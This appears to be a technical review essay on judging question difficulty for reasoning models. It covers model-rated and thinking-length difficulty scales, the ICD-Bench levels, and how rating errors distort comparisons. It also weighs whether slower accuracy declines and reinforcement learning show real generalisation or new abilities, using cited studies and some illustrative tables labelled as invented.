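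How much a related rater biases the ratings depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues asked models to rate how difficult questions were for students. When a model got one question wrong and another right, it rated the first as harder only about 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure for GPT-5 was 67%. Those ratings are only weakly related to the rater's own failures, so the bias is probably small. It could be larger with a prompt like the one in *3DS*, which asks about the model itself.

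### Thinking length as a rating

The length of a reasoning model's output can also serve as an indirect rating of difficulty. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) define a problem's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of tokens that one small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-4B, generates for it. They average two attempts and ignore whether the answers are right, so the method needs no answer key. The scale is also much finer than one with five levels.

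Jung and Jung (2025), in *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum*, propose counting the separate steps in a strong model's working instead, because one model may use a paragraph where another uses a line. They also suggest dividing the number of steps by ln(1 + t), where t is the number of tokens. Eight steps then score 1.33 if they take 400 tokens and 0.96 if they take 4,000. This stops a wordy model from inflating the rating, but it also lowers the rating of a problem whose individual steps are long because they are hard. The paper doesn't test whether step counts predict failure.

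Both measures become circular when the answer lengths come from the model being tested. A long answer may mean that the problem was hard, or that the model tends to check its work, which could be why it succeeds.

The worst case comes from the drop in thinking tokens that Shojaee and colleagues observed near the point of collapse. Here are invented results for three sizes of puzzle:

| Puzzle size | Reasoning model's tokens | Reasoning model (%) | Standard model (%) |
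|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,000 | 100 | 90 |
| Medium | 15,000 | 70 | 10 |
| Large | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher sorts the puzzles by size, the reasoning model loses 100 points from the smallest puzzles to the largest, and the standard model loses 90. If the researcher sorts them by how many tokens the reasoning model uses, the medium puzzles become the hardest group, and the largest puzzles, which the reasoning model fails completely, move to the middle. The reasoning model then loses only 30 points between the easiest and hardest groups, and the standard model loses 80.

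Taking the thinking length from an unrelated model reduces the circularity but leaves other problems. Ishraq and colleagues trained probes to predict thinking length from a model's internal state before it answers. Surface features of the problem explained about half the variance in the probes' predictions.

They used the predictions to judge whether a model's correct answer would stay correct if the problem were reworded. On one set of competition problems, when a robust problem was compared with a fragile one, the robust problem was rated easier about 88% of the time. On a second set, the figure was 35%, so the relationship reversed, probably because one damaging kind of rewording had been applied more often to that set's easy problems. A relationship between rated difficulty and performance on one set of problems may therefore not hold on another.

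### What wrong ratings do to the comparison

Some rating errors are less harmful than others. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. The standard model scores 90% on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones, while the reasoning model scores 95% and 65%. The rater then mislabels a random 25% of the questions in each group.

The group labelled easy is now three quarters easy and one quarter hard. The standard model scores 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75% on it, and 45% on the group labelled hard. The full results are:

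| | Labelled easy (%) | Labelled hard (%) | Drop with errors | True drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75 | 45 | 30 | 60 |
| Reasoning model | 87.5 | 72.5 | 15 | 30 |

Both measured drops are half their true size. The reasoning model still loses half as many points as the standard model, but the difference between the two drops shrinks from 30 points to 15, which is harder to detect in a small test.

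In general, if truly hard questions make up a share s₁ of the group labelled easy and s₂ of the group labelled hard, each model's measured drop is (s₂ − s₁) times its true drop. In the example, this factor is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The factor is the same for both models even if the rater's mistakes all go in one direction, such as calling hard questions easy. Such errors can shrink a real difference in points lost, but on average they can't create one.

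The rule assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to anything else that affects the models' accuracy. Length breaks that assumption. Suppose a rater calls every long question hard and every short one easy, and that long text makes the standard model less accurate but doesn't affect the reasoning model. With equal numbers of questions in each row, the results might be:

| Question | Standard model (%) | Reasoning model (%) |
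|---|---|---|
| Short and easy | 80 | 90 |
| Short and hard | 50 | 60 |
| Long and easy | 60 | 90 |
| Long and hard | 30 | 60 |

Both models average 30 points lower on questions that are really hard than on easy ones. The standard model falls from 70% to 40%, and the reasoning model falls from 90% to 60%. On the rater's scale, the standard model falls from 65% to 45%, while the reasoning model scores 75% on both groups. The reasoning model seems unaffected by difficulty here because the rater's scale tracks length, which doesn't affect its score.

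The same rater can hide a real difference. If length affects neither model and is unrelated to difficulty, half of the questions in each of the rater's groups are truly hard. The models from the first example would score 60% and 80% on both groups, so neither would show a decline, although their true drops are 60 and 30 points.

### The five levels of ICD-Bench

ICD-Bench is a set of 3,675 multiple-choice medical questions with difficulty levels from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Kansal and Jha (2026) used it in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* to argue that their training helps a small model most on the hardest questions. Nobody asked a model how hard the questions were, although the five levels look like a model's ratings.

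*Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, set the difficulty levels by having the reasoning model QwQ-32B answer each question 16 times and measuring its success rate. This is response-based difficulty from a single model. The paper then compared QwQ-32B with medical versions of the same model and found that their lead over it widened as the questions got harder. Some widening was almost inevitable, because the questions QwQ-32B failed most often were rated hardest. Other models also became less accurate with each harder level, so the scale does capture some difficulty that the models share.

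Kansal and Jha started from a different model, Qwen3 14B. They first trained it on worked medical examples (supervised fine-tuning), then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and mentions of the relevant medical concepts. On level 5, accuracy was 19.94% before this training, 48.93% after fine-tuning alone, and 56.75% after both stages.

The starting score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model favored particular wrong options rather than merely lacking the answers. That could happen if it shares weaknesses with QwQ-32B, which comes from the same developer. Questions with faulty answers in the key would also end up at level 5, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Language models wrote and checked the questions. In one published example, the official answer gives an overactive complement system (part of the immune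 system) as the cause, although the patient's complement levels are normal.

The reinforcement learning stage did not clearly slow the decline. Kansal and Jha report that it added 7 to 10 points at every difficulty level. The final model lost about 37 points between levels 1 and 5, and the model with fine-tuning alone must have lost between 35 and 38.

They also compared their model with QwQ-Med-3, a medical version of QwQ-32B, taking the most common of 16 answers from each:

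| Model | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) | Level 4 (%) | Level 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansal and Jha's model, 14 billion parameters | 94.23 | 85.63 | 80.33 | 71.50 | 59.05 |
| QwQ-Med-3, 32 billion parameters | 96.75 | 83.79 | 79.33 | 70.56 | 49.69 |

The smaller model loses 35 points over the five levels and QwQ-Med-3 loses 47. Kansal and Jha take this as a sign that their model reasons better and QwQ-Med-3 recalls facts better. But the model that QwQ-Med-3 was built on assigned the levels. If QwQ-Med-3 kept some of that model's strengths and weaknesses, it would do relatively well on level 1 and badly on level 5, as it does in the table, even if the two medical models were equally good.

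ICD-Bench has a second difficulty scale, the number of links that a question follows in a database of medical facts, and the results on this scale are very different. The final model did best on the longest questions, scoring 89.33% on those with five links, compared with 83.62% overall. There are only 225 of these questions, but the 95% interval of 84.6% to 92.7% is still above the overall score. More links evidently didn't make questions harder for this model. ICD-Bench reports that paths of more than three links often made little medical sense and that only a small, meaningful subset was kept for testing, so the long questions may be unusually clear.

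The training clearly improved the model's accuracy on these questions. However, it used questions generated from the same database as the test, and all the versions compared could write out their reasoning. The results therefore show the effect of medical training, and provide little evidence about whether reasoning models lose accuracy more slowly than standard ones as questions get harder.

### Validating the ratings

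Researchers who still want to use model ratings can catch most of these problems with six steps, preferably in this order:

1. **Fix the ratings before testing any model.** Record the exact model version, prompt and settings, and who the questions are meant to be hard for. A percentile is better than three or five labels, because researchers can sort it into equal groups even when the rater uses a narrow part of the scale. Rate each question several times and average the results.

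2. **Use raters unrelated to the tested models.** Choose at least two, from different developers, and compare how they order the questions. Agreement between them is necessary but doesn't prove that they are right, because models share errors.

3. **Audit a sample against people.** Ideally, people attempt the questions, since their labels are only another set of expectations. The sample should cover every level. If 50 of 200 audited questions are on the wrong side of an easy–hard split, the error rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 31%. With equal groups and errors that are random and equally common in both, a measured drop of 30 points would then correspond to a true drop of somewhere between 49 and 81.

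4. **Control for length.** Researchers can fit each model's results to

   log-odds = θⱼ − b·dᵢ + δ·Rⱼ·dᵢ − c·Lᵢ + κ·Rⱼ·Lᵢ,

   which adds length to the earlier test for a difference in slope. Here dᵢ is the question's rating, Lᵢ is the logarithm of its length, and θⱼ and Rⱼ are the model's ability and type, as before. A positive δ means that reasoning models decline more slowly with rated difficulty among questions of the same length, while κ captures any difference in how length affects them. If nearly all the long questions have high ratings, the formula can't separate the two effects, and the test needs some short hard questions and long easy ones.

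5. **Check for a steady decline.** Accuracy should fall from each level to the next for several models outside the comparison, both reasoning and standard. If it stays flat or rises, the levels don't measure difficulty for models, and the comparison should stop there.

6. **Repeat the comparison on a second scale.** Students' error rates or the results of unrelated models are good choices, because their errors are unlikely to match the rater's. If the reasoning model declines more slowly only on the rater's scale, the rating method is the most likely cause.

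## What a slower decline shows about generalisation

When a reasoning model's accuracy declines more slowly than a matched standard model's on a sound difficulty scale, researchers often call this better generalisation. That term covers at least four claims, and an accuracy curve alone supports only the weakest.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

| Claim about the model | Evidence needed |
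|---|---|
| It succeeds on harder problems of a familiar kind | An accuracy curve on new problems of that kind |
| It succeeds beyond the difficulty seen in training | The same curve, plus a record of how hard the training problems were |
| It uses one method at every size | Correct answers at every size, in every equivalent wording, with shortcuts ruled out |
| Its ability transfers to new kinds of problem | Tests on kinds of problem absent from training, before and after that training |

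An accuracy curve alone doesn't show whether a model has generalised beyond its training. If one model trained on grid puzzles with up to six houses and another on puzzles with up to four, the first model's accuracy would probably fall later, even if neither could solve puzzles larger than those in its training data. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by training models on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and testing them on sizes 8 to 10. The training data included every step of each solution, but this did not guarantee success on the larger puzzles. Success depended on the structure of the puzzle rather than the size of the model.

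A high, flat curve doesn't prove that a model uses one method, because some shortcuts work at every size. A curve for one type of puzzle also doesn't show how the model does on other types. Problems can be new in different ways, too. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, distinguishes problems that combine several learned strategies from problems that need a different way of thinking, such as working backwards instead of counting cases.

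### One rule for 4 names or 1,024

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tests whether models apply one rule reliably at every problem size. Each problem describes a line of people by comparing neighbours, as in "Amy is in front of Bob", and lists the comparisons in random order. The model then has to say whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. The rule for finding the answer is the same for 4 people as for 1,024.

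Every problem came in two wordings with the same answer. The second wording shuffled the comparisons again and reversed some of them, so "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". Under Jiang and Zhai's "competence-based evaluation", a model has a competence only if it answers correctly at every size and in every equivalent wording. A test of limited size can show that a model fails this standard, but not that it meets it.

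They ran GPT-5.4 at four effort settings on 200 pairs of problems at each of nine sizes, from 4 names to 1,024, and on another 200 pairs with 2,048 names. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Effort | 4–1,024 names, first wording | 4–1,024 names, second wording | 2,048 names, first wording | 2,048 names, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
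| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

With up to 1,024 names, reasoning clearly improves accuracy. The model and the prompts were the same at every setting, so the rise from 77.1% to 99.9% on the first wording comes from reasoning effort. Guessing would get 50% of these questions right, and after correcting for that, the share of answers the model knew rises from about 54% to nearly 100%.

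The results at these sizes don't show that GPT-5.4 at high effort had a method for lines of any length. With 2,048 names, it scored 94% on one wording and 65% on the other. It gave the same answer to both wordings in 67% of pairs, which implies that it got both right in only about 63%. Low effort was far ahead of no reasoning at the smaller sizes but behind it on both wordings at 2,048. None of these answers reached the token limit.

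Jiang and Zhai warn that a model can answer without working out the order of the line. Because the people in the question stand at the two ends, each appears in only one comparison. If that comparison puts Amy in front of somebody, Amy must be at the front of the line. The model therefore needs to find only one of as many as 2,047 comparisons. Adding names tests how well a model copes with a long input, not how many inferences it can chain together.

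They also produced the second wording differently at 2,048 names. At smaller sizes, their program reversed a block of comparisons from one end of the line, but at 2,048 it reversed each comparison with a probability of one half. The score of 65% may therefore reflect the new mixture of phrasings as well as the greater length. But the rule for solving the problem did not change, so the result still counts against the claim that the model applies one method regardless of size and wording.

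The paper also includes a flat curve that came from a shortcut. An earlier version of the program listed the names in the order the people stood. Jiang and Zhai fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on these problems, and it then scored at least 99% at every size up to 2,048 in both wordings. When they shuffled the list of names, it scored 62% and 66%, only a few points more than before the training. Jiang and Zhai say their tests with matched wordings revealed the discrepancy before they had found its cause.

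### From collapse to "no real reasoning"

When a model's accuracy collapses on harder puzzles, people may conclude that it was matching patterns even on the easier ones. They argue that a model with a real method for the Tower of Hanoi would solve ten disks as well as five.

One weakness of this argument is that small errors compound, so a solver that follows the method almost perfectly can still fail nearly every large puzzle. Another is that carrying out a long procedure is a different ability from finding one. For example, models that could write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi could not reliably list its moves.

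People also fail at puzzles, sometimes because they stop trying. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles, and attempts by several reasoning models. On the same puzzle, people who succeeded had spent longer on average than people who failed. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the answer grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter, so some failures involved little work. The reasoning models wrote longer working when they failed than when they succeeded. Few people would take a quick, abandoned attempt as proof that a person can't reason. But Wang's data don't include people's accuracy on puzzles of increasing size, so we can't tell from them whether people's accuracy collapses as models' accuracy does.

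These points don't explain every failure. Reasoning models also failed when they were well within their token limits, and they failed on Rameshkumar and colleagues' long shuffled chains, which required no choices. These failures are hard to attribute to bad planning or too few tokens, although they may reflect trouble with long inputs.

*LEAD* has the most detailed evidence on where such errors occur. It gave reasoning models the optimal strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time. Each request contained only the rules, the strategy and the current position, so the model didn't have to read a long history of its own work. Random slips would be spread fairly evenly over the moves, but in Checker Jumping most moves had an error rate near zero, while a few moves on large puzzles had error rates above 50%. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most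 8% at every step, for puzzles of up to 12 disks.

Repeating a request and taking the most common answer corrects random slips but not errors at these hard steps. Suppose a model chooses the right move at one step 40% of the time and the same wrong move the other 60%. A majority vote over 11 attempts would be right about 25% of the time, and one over 101 attempts only about 2% of the time.

The proposed remedy, also called LEAD, asks for the next eight moves whenever the votes on a single move disagree. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to notice and correct it. The program makes such requests from the current position and from the one before it, discards any answer that conflicts with moves already made, and takes a vote on the move in question. These are o4-mini's success rates over 50 runs:

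| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | One move at a time (%) | With voting (%) | With LEAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |

Larger puzzles were not always harder. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved none of the puzzles with 15 checkers of each colour but 96% of those with 16. With LEAD, it solved every puzzle at both sizes. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so their difficulty doesn't depend on the puzzle alone.

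If a model usually gets one position wrong even though its prompt contains the correct strategy, it isn't applying that strategy uniformly. This is stronger evidence against the claim that it uses one method at every size than a collapse in overall accuracy, which random slips could also cause. But o4-mini went from 0% to 76% on the 13-checker puzzle without further training, so a score of zero doesn't show that a model lacks the ability to solve a problem. An outside program organised the extra requests and the votes, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would recover unaided. The experiment tested only reasoning models, so we can't tell from it whether standard models have more of these hard steps.

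### Training at one difficulty and testing at another

Researchers who control a model's training can directly test the claim that it succeeds beyond that training. Kordi and colleagues had sorted each benchmark's questions into ten difficulty groups, so they fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every group with seven standard models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

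The gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the gap widened. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest questions in MMLU-Pro did well on the neighbouring groups, but its results worsened quickly from the middle of the difficulty scale onwards. When the gap was large, training sometimes lowered accuracy. Training on hard questions did not reliably improve results on easy ones either, and it worsened them on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

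This gives a simple alternative explanation for a slower decline. If a reasoning model was trained on many hard problems and its standard counterpart was not, the reasoning model could do better on hard test problems because they resemble its training problems. However, Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, and most of their groups had a few hundred questions or fewer, so their results don't show how far the effects of reinforcement learning extend.

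Jiang and Zhai tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-9B, which answered yes or no without written reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning on other relations, such as who arrived first, the model scored 100% on new problems about those relations but stayed at about 56% on "in front of" and "behind". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the first wording of these problems from 55.6% to 81.2%, even though the training problems did not use words for positions in a line. The training problems had at most 128 names each, and with 256 or more, the model's answers to the two wordings agreed less often than expected by chance, given how often it said yes or no overall. The ability transferred much better to new words than to longer problems. The two methods used different training data, so the experiment can't show that reinforcement learning is better in general.

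Small models trained from scratch provide cleaner evidence, because researchers know everything in their training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a model of 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 10 operations. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges, and tested the resulting models on problems of up to 20 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if the steps were also correct.

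Reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy on problems with 2 to 10 operations, but not the share of those problems solved within 128 attempts. On longer problems it could improve both if the training problems were slightly too hard for the original model. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also helped with problems of 15 to 20, which the original model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training problems were far too hard, as expected from a method that learns only from problems a model sometimes gets right.

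The researchers also tested transfer to a new setting by giving some problems the same arithmetic but a different story, such as a school instead of a zoo. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to the new story if simple examples of that story had made up at least 1% of the original training data, but not if they had made up 0.1% or less. A model can therefore learn to solve longer problems without being able to solve equivalent ones in an unfamiliar setting.

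Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how much more training models need as proofs get deeper. The models had to find which of several statements followed from a set of facts and rules. The number of reinforcement learning steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew in proportion to D^γ, where D is the depth of the proof. The exponent γ was 1.05 when all the rules were simple "if–then" statements and 2.60 when they could also include "and", "or", "not" and "for all". Doubling the depth thus takes about twice as much training with the simplest logic and about six times as much with the richest.

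They conclude that failures of long reasoning are not fundamental to the architecture of language models and that better training could reduce them. The scaling result covers depths the models trained on, so it isn't evidence that they succeed beyond that range. Training on the richest logic also raised average accuracy on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks by up to 10.66 points, which is evidence of transfer.

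### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, models solve more problems before reinforcement learning than after it. This suggests that a trained model's slower decline may reflect greater reliability rather than new ability, if the original model could already solve the hard problems occasionally. A plot of single-attempt accuracy would look the same in either case. A rise from 5% to 50% on hard problems could mean that the model now solves most of them half the time, having rarely solved them before, or that it can now solve many that it never could before.

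In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, accuracy on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two competition problems. By contrast, a model distilled from R1, meaning it was trained on R1's written reasoning, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Many small reasoning models are distilled, so the doubts about reinforcement learning do not automatically apply to them.

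Several later papers support this view. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that current reinforcement learning mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Those earlier versions already reasoned at length, so the comparison shows what further training adds to a reasoning model, not how reasoning models differ from standard ones.

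Yang divided each gain in accuracy into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and always got wrong. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. On the problems where training had helped at the lower limit, the trained models succeeded 68% of the time and the starting models 44%. The starting models reached 80% when given about 64,000 tokens.

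When the starting models had enough room to finish their answers, most of the gain from training came from being right more often. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only about five (3.5%) held up. Harder problems usually need longer answers, so a model that has learned to finish in time can show a slower decline in accuracy without having learned to solve anything new.

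Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from individual tokens. On 120 AIME problems, the training had raised a small model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the original model begin its answers with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. When the original model wrote the text but took the trained model's choice wherever their preferred next tokens differed, it scored 18.4%. Replacing 4% of the tokens therefore recovered about 90% of the gain. A small share of tokens can have a large effect because each one affects everything written after it. The answers also became almost twice as long.

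Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to shorten strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". The problems had five levels of difficulty, each requiring one more step than the last. The model could use up to 256 tokens per answer, which was enough to solve the easiest level by applying one rule at a time. The reinforcement learning used only the three easiest levels. Before this training, the model solved none of the 32 problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems on those levels within 16 attempts.

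The trained model succeeded by combining several rules into one valid step, which its original training had never included. In a similar experiment, Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. On four increasingly hard levels of 40 problems each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts. The starting version rarely solved problems at these levels within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one kind of combined step that the training had never required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

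This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new procedure from familiar parts and use it on problems harder than those in training. But the problems count as difficult here because the ordinary solution is too long for the token limit. With a longer limit, the starting model might have solved them that way, so part of the gain is what Yang calls finishing.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model needs outside help before it can learn from problems it never solves. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first strengthens what a model already does, and may extend its abilities if training continues long enough. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus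 close to Zhang, Neubig and Yue's finding that new abilities appear mainly on problems just beyond what the model can already do. Unless a comparison allows the model from before the training many attempts, and both models a generous token limit, a slower decline is better described as a gain in reliability than as a new ability.

### Success on a single very hard problem

If a model solved a problem that nobody had solved before, such as an open question in mathematics, it could not have copied a complete solution from its training data. The success would therefore be strong evidence of what the model can do. It would also make it difficult to argue that the same model's collapse on long puzzles shows an inability to reason.

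Such a success would be much weaker evidence that reasoning models decline more slowly than standard ones. Testing that claim requires a comparison with a standard model given the same tools, computing time and human help. It also requires a count of the equally hard problems that the same system failed to solve, because a single success is not enough to plot an accuracy curve. The success would not show that a model uses one method at every problem size either, since a system that can solve an open problem might still give different answers to two wordings of a question about 2,048 people in a line.
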